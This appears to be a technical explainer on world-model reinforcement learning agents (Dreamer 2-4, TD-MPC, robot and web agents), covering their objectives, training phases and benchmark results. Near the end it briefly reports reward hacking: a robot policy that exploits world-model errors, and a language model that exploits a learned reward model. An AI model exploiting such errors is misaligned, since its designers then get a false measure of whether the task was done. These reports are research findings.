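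**Version 2** plays Atari games, where joystick actions are discrete, so the smooth formula for $a$ no longer works. Part of its latent state is also discrete, made up of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. To get gradients through these discrete samples, version 2 uses straight-through estimation. The rollout uses the sampled action, but the gradient calculation treats that action as if it were the vector of action probabilities. The resulting gradient is less noisy than REINFORCE's but biased, meaning that it can be wrong even on average.

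The actor's objective in version 2 combines the two methods. At each imagined step, training raises

$$\rho\,\bigl[V^\lambda_t - v(s_t)\bigr]\ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \;+\; (1-\rho)\,V^\lambda_t \;+\; \eta\,\mathrm{H}\bigl[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr]$$

The first term is REINFORCE with the critic as baseline, and Dreamer treats the bracket as a constant when computing the gradient. The second term passes gradients back through the model. The third is an entropy bonus, which encourages exploration by rewarding the actor for keeping its choices random.

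The formula allows a mixture, but the final settings used only one method at a time. Hafner and colleagues set $\rho = 1$ for Atari, which is pure REINFORCE, and $\rho = 0$ for simulated robots. They also tested the effect of removing each method on 55 Atari games, using a slightly earlier agent that mixed both. Without the straight-through gradients, the agent did better on 18 games and worse on 24. Removing REINFORCE instead improved results on 5 games and worsened them on 44, which the researchers attribute to the bias of the straight-through gradients.

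**Version 3** uses REINFORCE for both discrete and continuous actions. At each imagined step, it raises

$$\frac{V^\lambda_t - v(s_t)}{\max(1, S)}\,\ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \;+\; \eta\,\mathrm{H}\bigl[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr]$$

$S$ is a running estimate of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the λ-returns. In the worked example, $V^\lambda_1 - v(s_1)$ is 7.234. If $S$ is 20, the actor's update divides this difference by 20 and uses 0.36. If $S$ is below 1, the update leaves the difference unchanged, because dividing by a small number would amplify noise when the agent has found hardly any reward.

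This normalization lets version 3 use the same entropy weight, $\eta = 0.0003$, on every task. If someone multiplied all the rewards in a game by 100, the actor would eventually get nearly the same updates, provided $S$ was already above 1. With the 25 actions available in version 3's Minecraft experiment, entropy is at most 3.2, so the entropy bonus is at most about 0.001. Normalized returns typically span a range of up to about 1, so the bonus matters mainly where the predicted returns hardly differ.

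Version 3 no longer trains the actor with the reward model's gradient. It uses only a score for each sampled action, as in Williams's original REINFORCE algorithm. However, PyTorch's *DreamerV3ActorLoss* passes gradients back through the model when the actions are continuous.

Version 3 also changes how the reward model represents large rewards. The network outputs probabilities for a set of possible rewards, rather than a single number, and the prediction is their weighted average. The spacing between the possible rewards grows with their size. This keeps large rewards from destabilizing training while still giving the right expected value. If a state brings a reward of 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, a well-trained version 3 reward model predicts 50. A network trained with a squared error to predict the logarithm of one plus the reward would give an output corresponding to a reward of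 about 9, and the actor would undervalue risky actions.

### Atari results for version 2

Hafner and colleagues trained a separate version 2 agent on each of 55 Atari games for 200 million frames. Each run took under ten days on a single GPU. They used "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a fixed sequence. They compared these agents with model-free agents based on Q-learning.

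| Agent | Median, gamer-normalized | Mean, record-normalized and capped |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer version 2 | 2.15 | 0.28 |
| IQN | 1.29 | 0.21 |
| Rainbow | 1.47 | 0.17 |
| DQN | 0.65 | 0.12 |

In the first column, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is a professional gamer's score. On that scale, version 2 was the first agent to reach human-level performance by learning inside a separately trained world model. In the second column, 1 is the human world record, and scores above the record count as 1. The researchers prefer this measure because a few easy games cannot dominate it. By this measure, the agent was still far below the best human scores.

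Version 2 did poorly on Video Pinball. Hafner and colleagues suggest this is because the ball occupies a single pixel, so the world model can reconstruct the image well without tracking the ball. If the latent state omits the ball, neither the reward model nor the actor can use its position.

Another experiment tested which predictions shape the latent state. When the researchers stopped image prediction errors from changing it, the gamer-normalized median fell from 1.64 to 0.04. When they stopped reward prediction errors from changing it instead, the median was 1.68, though the agent did worse on 22 games and better on 15. The reward model could still learn to read rewards from the latent state. Hafner and colleagues also found that version 3 relies mainly on learning from its inputs.

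Much of the processing in version 2 develops because it helps to predict images, and reward has little effect on it. Reward mainly affects how the actor uses the output of that processing. This is relevant to Turner's view that reward shapes an agent's cognition.

### More than 150 tasks with one configuration

Hafner and colleagues tested version 3 on eight sets of tasks. They compared it with PPO and with agents that other researchers had specialized for each set.

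| Benchmark | Tasks | Data | Result of version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 games | 200 million frames | Above MuZero, Rainbow and IQN |
| ProcGen, games with random levels | 16 games | 50 million frames | Above PPG and Rainbow |
| DMLab, 3D environments | 30 tasks | 100 million frames | Above IMPALA and R2D2+, which had 10 times the data |
| Atari100k | 26 games | 400,000 frames | Below EfficientZero, above the others |
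| Robot control from joint data | 20 tasks | 1 million steps | Level with DMPO and TD-MPC2 |
| Robot control from images | 20 tasks | 1 million steps | Above DrQ-v2 and TD-MPC2 |
| BSuite, tests of specific abilities | 23 environments | Set by the benchmark | Above Boot DQN |
| Minecraft | 1 task | 100 million steps | The only agent to find diamonds |

Version 3 beat PPO on every benchmark when both agents had the same amount of data, but they did not use the same amount of computation. PPO ran about ten times faster than Dreamer did at its lowest training intensity.

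Two settings in the "one configuration" also varied between benchmarks. In the preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) list replay ratios from 32 for Atari and Minecraft to 1,024 for BSuite. The replay ratio is the number of recorded steps that Dreamer trains on for each new step it collects. They also used a smaller network for robot control, though they say the larger one performs equally well there. The learning rates, discount factor, rollout length and other settings stayed the same.

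In Minecraft, players explore a randomly generated world, gather materials and craft tools. Diamonds lie deep underground, and experienced players take about 20 minutes to get one. The agent received a reward of 1 the first time in an episode that it obtained each of twelve items, starting with a log and ending with a diamond. It also received 0.01 for each heart of health it regained and −0.01 for each heart it lost. Episodes lasted up to 30 minutes, or 36,000 steps.

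All ten version 3 agents found at least one diamond in Minecraft during training, without human demonstrations. At the end of training, though, only 0.4% of episodes included a diamond. The average return was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO. VPT, an earlier system, had obtained diamonds using human gameplay recordings and 720 GPUs for nine days, while each Dreamer agent used one GPU for the same length of time. However, VPT's controls were harder. Dreamer's environment offered ready-made crafting actions. It also let blocks break within a few steps, because an agent pressing buttons at random would almost never hold the mouse button down long enough to break one.

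The result shows how much a critic can add to short rollouts by estimating the rewards that come after them. Fifteen steps cover only three quarters of a second in the game. Distant rewards still count for little because of the discount factor, which gives a reward of 1 that is one minute away a present value of only about 0.03. The eventual diamond therefore has almost no effect on what the actor learns to do at the start of an episode. Rewards for nearer milestones guide it towards logs, planks and tools, so much of the long-term plan comes from the designers' reward scheme. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, later reported obtaining diamonds with Dreamer 4 using only recorded data.

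### What runs when Dreamer acts

When a new image arrives, Dreamer's encoder and recurrent network update the latent state, and the actor uses that state to choose an action. The reward model and the critic do not run. Hafner and colleagues describe version 3 as choosing actions "without lookahead".

PlaNet and Dreamer both learn to predict reward, but only PlaNet uses those predictions to choose an action. Its planner needs the reward model to rank action sequences. A trained Dreamer agent would act exactly as before without its reward model and critic.

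The same difference appears in the maze where the reward moves to the blue door. Retraining the reward model is enough to redirect PlaNet but not Dreamer, because Dreamer's actor still heads for the red exit. The actor needs further training on rollouts that include the new predicted reward. If the world model already covers the way to the blue door, this training needs no new experience in the maze, though experiments with changed rewards would have to show how well it works in practice. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, considers it an advantage of world models that designers can reuse them for a new task by changing the goal or reward. Reusing the world model saves an agent like Dreamer from relearning how the environment works, but its actor still has to learn the new task.

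During ordinary training, Dreamer alternates between acting and updating, so changes in the reward model affect its behaviour after a delay. The latent state must also contain the information that the reward model uses to predict reward. The actor receives the same latent state and could learn to respond to that information, but its update doesn't require it to.

### Turner's argument with imagined reward

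Turner limited his claim to model-free methods, which excludes Dreamer, but version 3 still trains its actor with REINFORCE. For the actor, the main difference is that the return comes from imagined rather than real experience. In the earlier example of a policy with one weight, an imagined return of 1 for going left changes the weight by the same amount as a real one, and again leaves no record of the reward.

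So the core of Turner's argument applies to the actor, with predicted reward in place of environment reward. Training raises the predicted return plus a small entropy bonus, but the actor need not represent predicted reward or use it to compare actions. His description of training as strengthening or weakening actions the actor has tried fits version 1 less well, because the reward model's gradient can move the actor towards a better action that no rollout contained.

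Predicted rewards can influence the actor even when the environment provides no such rewards. Hafner and colleagues noticed that a randomly initialized reward model and critic could predict large rewards at the start of training, which delayed learning. They fixed this by initializing the output weights of both networks to zero, so that the agent initially predicts no reward.

The analogy with model-free training is weaker for rewards that the agent has never received. In Turner's drug example, the agent never learns to seek the drug because it never tries the drug. But a Dreamer agent can try dangerous actions in imagination without harm. If the reward model predicts a high reward for one of them, the actor's update makes that action more likely, even though the agent has never taken it in the environment.

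Imagined rollouts start from states the agent has visited, last 15 steps and follow the current actor's choices, so they stay close to past experience. The reward model has no data on the drug, so it will predict a high reward only if the drug resembles something that was rewarding before, and that prediction may be wrong.

Turner expected intelligent agents to protect their goals by avoiding certain experiences. Dreamer's training also makes this harder. The actor influences which new experiences the agent collects, but it does not choose which recorded states become starting points for training. An agent that now avoids a room may still train on rollouts that begin there, because an earlier version of its actor went in.

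Dreamer also trains far more for each real step. Hafner and colleagues report that version 2 learned from 468 billion imagined states during 50 million real inputs, or about 9,400 for each input. The PPO agent in the version 3 experiments passes over each batch of experience three times. The extra training can bring Dreamer's actor closer to maximizing predicted return, at least in situations the rollouts cover well. In those situations, this weakens the objection that training stops well short of a maximum.

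More training does not settle what the actor will do in unfamiliar situations. In Turner's example of the red goal, Dreamer could come to rely on colour in either its reward model or its actor. If the reward model learns to predict reward from the colour red, extra imagined training will make the actor better at reaching red objects. Alternatively, the reward model may recognise the goal correctly while the actor heads for red objects, because heading for the goal and heading for red earned the same predicted return.

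PlaNet and Dreamer can behave differently in the maze with the repainted dead end. If the dead end is repainted after training and the reward model wrongly predicts reward there, PlaNet will head for it as soon as its search finds a route. Dreamer's actor will go there only if its weights happen to steer it towards the exit's colour. If training continues, imagined rollouts that reach the dead end will train the actor to go there until real visits bring rewards of 0 and correct the reward model.

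## Dreamer 4: a policy that never receives environment reward

Dreamer versions 1 to 3 alternate between imagined rollouts and new episodes, which can correct the reward model. Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in September 2025, learns entirely from recordings of people playing Minecraft and enters the game only after training, so it collects no experience that could correct its reward model. The researchers chose this setting with robots in mind, since running a partly trained robot is often unsafe and requires someone to reset the scene and provide rewards in real time.

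Training has three phases. The agent first learns to predict video, then learns to copy the players' actions and predict rewards, and finally improves its policy by reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts.

### Phase 1: predicting video

Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent world model of its predecessors with a much larger transformer. One network compresses each video frame into a list of numbers. Another predicts these numbers for the next frame from the preceding frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Neither network is trained on rewards at this stage of training. The world model runs at 21 frames per second on a single GPU, slightly faster than the game.

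Hafner and colleagues tested whether the model responds correctly to actions by having a person play Minecraft with the model generating every frame. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model they tested. But the model's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory it generates sometimes change for no reason.

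### Phase 2: copying actions and fitting rewards

The second phase adds extra inputs to the transformer, called agent tokens, which carry the current task. There are 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe. Small networks called heads read the transformer's output at these tokens, $h_t$, and predict the recorded actions and rewards. Training minimizes

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{8} \ln p(a_{t+n} \mid h_t) \;-\; \sum_{n=0}^{8} \ln p(r_{t+n} \mid h_t)$$

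alongside the video objective. The first sum is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy head to choose the actions that the human players chose. The second fits the reward model. Both heads predict the current step and the next eight.

The agent tokens can attend to the video, but the video predictions cannot attend to the agent tokens. Otherwise the model might learn that logs tend to appear when the task is to mine a log, regardless of the agent's actions.

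The rewards come from game events logged in the recordings. For each task, the researchers' code assigns a reward when the matching event occurs, such as a player crafting a stick. These are environment rewards, but the code added them after the recordings were made, so the players never saw them. In Dreamer 4, only the reward head is trained to predict them.

They do affect the policy indirectly. Half of the training sequences are sampled uniformly from the recordings, and the other half all accomplish one of the tasks. Before reinforcement learning begins, the policy head learns to imitate only the successful half. The video objective uses only the uniform half, because a world model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often.

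### Phase 3: reinforcement learning on imagined rollouts

The third phase freezes the transformer and the reward head, and trains only the policy head and a new value head, which serves as the critic. Rollouts start from recorded play. The policy head picks actions, the transformer simulates the results and the reward head predicts the rewards. The critic learns from λ-returns, as in earlier versions.

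The actor's update is new. It uses PMPO, a method that Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*. For each imagined action, Dreamer 4 computes the advantage $A_t = V^\lambda_t - v(s_t)$, which measures how much better the rollout went than the critic expected. It puts the states where $A_t \geq 0$ into a set $\mathcal{D}^+$ and the rest into $\mathcal{D}^-$, and then minimizes

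$$-\,\alpha\,\operatorname{mean}_{\mathcal{D}^+}\bigl[\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr] \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\operatorname{mean}_{\mathcal{D}^-}\bigl[\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr] \;+\; \beta\,\operatorname{mean}_{\text{all}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{prior}})\bigr]$$

The first term makes actions more likely if they went at least as well as expected, and the second makes the others less likely. Each term averages over its own set of actions, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the two sets equal weight. If the first set has 900 actions and the second has 100, each action in the second set counts nine times as much as each action in the first.

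The third term, weighted by $\beta = 0.3$, penalizes the policy for departing from $\pi_{\text{prior}}$, a frozen copy of the cloned policy from phase 2. PMPO needs a penalty like this because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so the second term alone could push the policy away from bad actions indefinitely. When Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained only on negative examples, learning could quickly collapse without the penalty.

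Dreamer 4 reverses the direction of the KL divergence in the original method. The original mainly penalizes a policy for dropping actions that the prior takes, while the reversed version mainly penalizes it for adopting actions that the prior avoids. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the prior, which here is the cloned policy, takes one of them 0.1% of the time. If the new policy takes that action half the time, the KL divergence is 2.76 in Dreamer 4's direction and 0.69 in the original one. Dreamer 4's penalty therefore does more to keep the policy within the range of things that human players do.

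### Why this is not expected return

PMPO uses the sign of the advantage and ignores its size. Suppose a batch contains four imagined actions, and version 3's normalizing constant $S$ is 10. The weight on each action's log-probability would be:

| Advantage | Weight in version 3 | Weight in Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| −2 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| −5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

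An advantage of 10 has 100 times as much weight in DreamerV3's policy update as an advantage of 0.1, but the two have equal weight in Dreamer 4's.

This can change which action the policy learns to prefer. Suppose that going left leads to a return of 20 in one imagined rollout out of ten and 0 in the others, while going right leads to 2 in half of them and 0 in the rest. Left has an average return of 2 and right has an average of 1. If the policy chooses each half the time, an accurate critic estimates 1.5. A typical 100 rollouts then look like this:

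| | Better than expected | Worse than expected | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5 | 45 | +0.5 |
| Right | 25 | 25 | −0.5 |

REINFORCE would make left more likely, because its average advantage is positive. Ignoring the KL penalty, PMPO gives left a total weight of $0.5 \times 5/30 - 0.5 \times 45/70$, about −0.24, and gives right +0.24. PMPO therefore trains the policy to go right, which beats the critic's estimate more often but earns half as much. Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive the method from the goal of maximizing the probability of a good outcome, "as opposed to classic expected reward maximization".

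Such lopsided gambles are probably rare in the Minecraft experiment, where the reward at each step is either 0 or 1. Because PMPO uses only the sign of each advantage, it keeps tasks with large returns from dominating tasks with small ones without needing version 3's normalization. Rescaling the rewards leaves every sign unchanged once the reward head and critic have adapted. It also leaves the balance between reward and imitation unchanged, whereas under an ordinary expected-return objective, very large rewards would outweigh the KL penalty.

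A wrong reward model can still harm the policy even though PMPO ignores the size of the advantage, because an overestimated reward can turn a negative advantage positive. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also used PMPO to finetune a language model against a learned reward model. The version that used both good and bad examples improved fastest, but partway through training it began to exploit the reward model's errors and did worse in an independent comparison.

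### Diamonds without playing

OpenAI collected the recordings for VPT from paid contractors, who played for 2,541 hours. Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting with an empty inventory in a random world. Unlike DreamerV3, which had ready-made crafting actions, Dreamer 4 had to craft items by using a mouse in the game's menus.

The designers gave the policy a list of 25 instructions: mine 10 logs, craft 20 planks, craft a crafting table and so on, up to mining diamonds. They therefore wrote the overall plan, and the policy had to carry out each step.

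The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained each item. All the agents except Dreamer 4 learned only by behaviour cloning. The VPT column shows the version without reinforcement learning, finetuned on early-game play. "Cloning from scratch" starts from random weights, and "Gemma 3" starts from a vision-language model pretrained on images and text. "World model + cloning" is Dreamer 4 after phase 2.

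| Item | Dreamer 4 | World model + cloning | Gemma 3 | Cloning from scratch | VPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 65.3 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 4.7 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 52.6 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 6.9 |
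| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first two columns of figures show the effect of imagined reward. It made no difference to the easy items, where the cloned policy already succeeded almost every time, but it raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9% to 29.0%. In successful episodes, the average time to make an iron pickaxe also fell from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. The agent obtained diamonds in seven of 1,000 episodes, so the iron items are better evidence that imagination training works.

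Learning to predict video contributed more than imagined reward for every item except the diamond. For iron pickaxes, it raised the success rate of cloning from 0.6% to 16.9%. Without the instructions, cloning with the world model produced an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of episodes.

This complicates the comparison with VPT, which had no instructions. VPT had also cloned 270,000 hours of web video, about 100 times as much as Dreamer 4 used. But an agent trained from scratch to clone the contractors' recordings, also without instructions, made a wooden pickaxe in 33.8% of episodes, while VPT made none. The quantity of data was therefore not VPT's main problem.

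Hafner and colleagues did not test the sign-based objective or the KL penalty separately. Their results show that phase 3 as a whole improves on imitation, but not how much either choice contributes.

### What Dreamer 4 optimizes

Training pushes Dreamer 4's policy toward actions that lead to higher returns than the critic predicts, as measured by a reward model fitted to recorded play, while keeping it close to what human players would do. When the agent acts, it chooses actions using only the policy head, as in earlier versions, and does not maximize anything.

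As in version 3, the policy does not have to represent predicted reward. But it could easily do so, because it receives the same $h_t$ as the reward head, and phase 2 trained $h_t$ to predict rewards up to eight steps ahead. Nobody has tested whether the policy uses that information.

Turner's argument about the drug fits Dreamer 4 less well, because an offline agent can learn from the recorded experience of others. If a recorded player took the drug and the designers' code assigned a high reward, the reward head would learn to predict that reward, and imagined rollouts could begin just before the player took it. The same would apply to a recording of someone tampering with the reward. If players rarely took the drug in that situation, the KL penalty would make the policy less likely to take it, but would not rule it out.

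### Robots and web agents

Several groups have since trained other kinds of agent in learned world models. *World-VLA-Loop*, by Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), is the closest to Dreamer 4. It trains a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The policy first imitates demonstrations, then practises inside a video model. A reward head on the video model predicts whether the robot has succeeded. Like PlaNet's reward model, this head learns by minimizing squared error, in this case against recorded success labels.

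A threshold turns the head's output into success or failure, and the policy learns by comparing imagined attempts in groups of eight. On a real robot, the success rate rose from 13.3% to 36.7% for placing a cup on a plate, and from 26.7% to 40.0% for pushing a cube into a dustpan. Each rate comes from only 30 attempts.

After this first round, the robot had learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly, because the world model did not predict the results of that movement accurately. Liu and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. They ran the new policy on the real robot, added the recordings to the training data and repeated the process, and success rose to 50.0% and 53.3%. Dreamer 4's policy also starts from imitation and optimizes the output of a reward model fitted to recorded outcomes. However, Dreamer 4 does not run the new policy in the real environment to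 collect more training data.

The experiments also show why the data needs to include failures. On one task, the outcome in the generated video matched the real one in 92% of cases when the data included attempts that narrowly failed, but in only 60% when the researchers left them out. Removing the reward head reduced the match to 68%, so learning to predict reward improved this system's video predictions. In Dreamer version 2, by contrast, reward prediction had contributed little to the latent state.

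*VLAW*, by Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), trains its policy entirely by imitation. Its reward model, a vision-language model finetuned on real success labels, classifies imagined attempts as successes or failures. The policy then imitates only the successes, much like PMPO with only its first term. Guo and colleagues show that this approximates maximizing reward with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy, and they attribute an improvement of 11.6% to the imagined attempts. The policy also learns directly from environment reward, because it imitates real attempts that people labelled as successful.

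Some agents have no recorded reward to predict. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to use websites, with another language model simulating the pages. After each simulated session, a model judges whether the agent completed the task, and this judgement is the reward. As with MineCLIP, the agent therefore optimizes a model's assessment of success rather than a prediction of environment reward. *World-Gymnast* (2026) does the same for robots, using a vision-language model as the judge.

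DynaWeb still relies heavily on imitation, since half of its training sessions are real expert demonstrations. The agent succeeded on 31.0% of WebArena benchmark tasks, compared with 15.8% for the cloned agent it started from. When Ding and colleagues trained it only on imagined sessions, it tended to do worse than the cloned agent.

DreamGym, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, falls between these cases. A language model reasons in writing about what an agent's action would do, then outputs the next state and a reward, which is 1 only when the agent completes the task. It learns this reasoning from explanations of recorded transitions and their rewards, so the reward is partly a prediction based on past outcomes and partly the model's own judgement. Standard methods such as PPO train the agent to maximize this reward.

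## TD-MPC and TD-MPC2: short searches completed by a learned value function

At every step, PlaNet searches for actions with high predicted reward, but it ignores rewards beyond its planning horizon. Dreamer's critic accounts for later rewards, but Dreamer doesn't search when it acts. TD-MPC combines the two approaches by searching over short action sequences and using a critic to estimate the rewards that would follow each one. Hansen, Wang and Su (2022) introduced it in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, mainly to control simulated robots. The name joins temporal-difference learning (TD), which trains the critic, to model-predictive control (MPC).

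### Five networks and one score

| Part | Formula | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | $z_t = h(s_t)$ | The latent state, from joint data or camera images |
| Latent dynamics | $z_{t+1} = d(z_t, a_t)$ | The next latent state |
| Reward model | $\hat r_t = R(z_t, a_t)$ | The reward for this step |
| Critic | $Q(z_t, a_t)$ | The return from this step onwards |
| Actor | $\pi(z_t)$ | An action with a high $Q$ |

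The model is deterministic, so the same action sequence always produces the same imagined rollout. PlaNet did not learn without the stochastic part of its model, but Hansen and colleagues found that deterministic networks were enough, even for tasks with camera images.

To score a candidate plan, TD-MPC starts from the current latent state $z_0$, rolls the plan forward and computes

$$\phi = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t R(z_t, a_t) \;+\; \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$$

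The sum covers the $H$ steps of the plan, and the last term estimates the return from all later steps. Without that term, this would be PlaNet's score with discounting. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), which presents an improved version of the agent, explains that the term makes the score an estimate of the entire return.

The critic changes the result of the invented example in which PlaNet missed a reward of 10. Suppose that $H = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that the episode ends after step 4, and that the critic has learned exactly what step 4 brings:

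| Candidate | First action | Predicted rewards, steps 1 to 3 | Critic's estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.5 | 0, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.27 |
| C | −0.8 | 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 9.70 |

C now ranks first, although the planning horizon has not changed. C's score comes entirely from the critic, so the planner would still miss the reward if the critic had not learned about it.

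### The search, step by step

TD-MPC searches with a method called Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI). In the 2022 version, with $H = 5$, each decision goes as follows:

1. The planner starts with a Gaussian distribution over action sequences. It takes the mean from its previous solution, shifted forward by one step, but makes the variance large again so that it doesn't get stuck near the old plan.
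2. It draws 512 sequences from this distribution and adds about 5% more by letting the actor choose the actions in the model.
3. It computes the score $\phi$ of every sequence.
4. It keeps the 64 sequences with the highest scores.
5. It fits a new Gaussian to them, giving sequence $i$ the weight $e^{\tau \phi_i}$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the best sequences dominate.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, usually for six rounds in total, then draws an action from the final Gaussian for the current step and executes it.

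PlaNet's cross-entropy method also refits a Gaussian to the best sequences, but it weights them equally. In the example, suppose the planner keeps B and C. With equal weights, the new mean for the first action is −0.15, halfway between a push to the right and a push to the left, and the standard deviation is 0.65. With TD-MPC2's temperature of 0.5, C gets about 68 times as much weight as B. The new mean is −0.78 and the standard deviation is 0.16, so the next round samples mostly around C.

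If the planner kept A and B instead, B would count only 1.3 times as much as A because their scores are so close. The refit therefore depends on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave PlaNet's refit unchanged, but TD-MPC's would concentrate much more on the top sequence, even if that sequence's score is high only because the critic overestimates it.

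The planner scores the actor's sequences together with the others. It drops those that score poorly and uses the rest to fit the next Gaussian.

To keep the agent exploring early in training, the planner holds the standard deviation above a minimum that falls from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first 25,000 decisions. It also starts with a horizon of 1 and lengthens it gradually, because the model's early errors would dominate a longer plan.

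### How the critic and actor learn

TD-MPC alternates between collecting experience with the planner and training on recorded sequences. In each update, it encodes only the first observation of a sequence and rolls the latent state forward using the actions that the agent actually took. At every step it reduces

$$c_1\bigl(R(z,a) - r\bigr)^2 + c_2\bigl(Q(z,a) - [\,r + \gamma\, Q^-(z', \pi(z'))\,]\bigr)^2 + c_3\bigl\|d(z,a) - h^-(s')\bigr\|^2$$

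Here $r$ is the recorded environment reward, $s'$ is the next observation and $z'$ is the next latent state. $Q^-$ and $h^-$ are slowly updated copies of the critic and encoder, which keep the targets from changing abruptly as the networks change. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ weight the terms.

The second term is temporal-difference learning. TD-MPC computes the target with the actor's action in the next state, because searching for the best action for every target would take a great deal of computation. A separate update trains the actor to maximize $Q(z, \pi(z))$ by following the critic's gradient, as in D4PG. As in Dreamer, this update changes only the actor's weights.

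TD-MPC uses the environment reward in the critic's target, not the reward model's prediction. It uses the reward model's predictions at every decision, but trains neither the critic nor the actor on them. The reward model affects training only indirectly, by shaping the latent state and influencing which experience the planner collects. Dreamer does almost the reverse, training its actor on the reward model's predictions and then acting without them.

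The critic estimates the return that the actor would obtain, but the agent follows the planner. If the planner acts better than the actor, even a perfect critic would underestimate the agent's return.

### A latent state built around reward

PlaNet and Dreamer learn their latent states mainly by predicting images, whereas TD-MPC has no network that outputs images or joint positions. Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting observations forces a model to represent everything in the scene, including irrelevant details such as shading. TD-MPC's latent state only has to support predictions of the next reward, the return and the next latent state.

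The third term of the loss trains this last prediction by comparing the dynamics network's output with the encoder's output for the next real observation. An encoder that always gave the same output would satisfy this term perfectly, but the other two terms discourage that because a constant output is useless for predicting rewards and values that vary.

The 2022 paper overstates the case when it describes the latent representation as learned "purely from rewards". On 15 control tasks, the agent did worse without the third term. Replacing that term with observation prediction or a contrastive loss (which trains a network to tell matching pairs of inputs from others) also gave better results than omitting it, though less consistently. Predicting reward and value was therefore not enough of a training signal by itself.

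Still, reward has more influence on the latent state in TD-MPC than in Dreamer version 2, where blocking the reward model's influence on it hardly changed the median score. A feature that has never helped to predict reward or value may disappear from TD-MPC's latent state. In the maze, for example, PlaNet has to encode the blue door's colour to reconstruct the camera image. If the colour has never mattered for reward, TD-MPC may encode a blue door and a grey one identically. A new reward model could then not predict different rewards for the two doors until the encoder changed as well. The encoder may still keep the colour, because the loss does not penalize extra information that is easy to predict.

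To test how much of the model carries over between related tasks, Hansen and colleagues trained agents to walk and then finetuned them to run. Freezing the encoder made almost no difference. Freezing the dynamics network too made learning much slower, which suggests that this network had learned something specific to walking, even though the robot and its physics had not changed. The researchers expect a general-purpose model to benefit more than theirs from unrelated tasks in the same environment.

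### Results of the first version

The 2022 paper covers 92 tasks. Six of them are the tasks from the original PlaNet paper, here learned from images with only 100,000 simulator steps, or about 100 episodes:

| Task | PlaNet | Dreamer version 1 | DrQ | TD-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 563 | 326 | 759 | 770 |
| Reacher | 82 | 314 | 601 | 628 |
| Cup | 710 | 246 | 913 | 933 |
| Finger | 560 | 341 | 901 | 943 |
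| Walker | 221 | 277 | 612 | 577 |
| Cheetah | 165 | 235 | 344 | 222 |
| Average | 384 | 290 | 688 | 679 |

TD-MPC did much better than PlaNet and Dreamer on average, but no better than DrQ, a model-free agent that learns from randomly shifted copies of each image. TD-MPC also shifts its images randomly, so part of its lead over PlaNet and Dreamer may come from the shifting rather than from planning with a critic.

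The results with joint data are stronger evidence for the method. TD-MPC was the first agent with a documented solution to the suite's dog tasks, which have 38 action dimensions. It also solved one of the walking tasks in about half an hour on a single GPU. LOOP, an earlier agent that combines planning with a critic and whose model predicts the robot's full state, took 7.7 hours.

A planner that used the true simulator but no critic did well on locomotion and failed on tasks with sparse rewards. It looked ten steps ahead, twice as far as TD-MPC, so a perfect model and a longer horizon did not make up for the missing critic. It also tried fewer action sequences per round, which may have contributed to its failures. TD-MPC struggled on one sparse-reward task, in which a finger has to turn an object to a target, and learned it more slowly than the model-free agent SAC. The researchers suggest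 that TD-MPC needs better exploration.

### TD-MPC2

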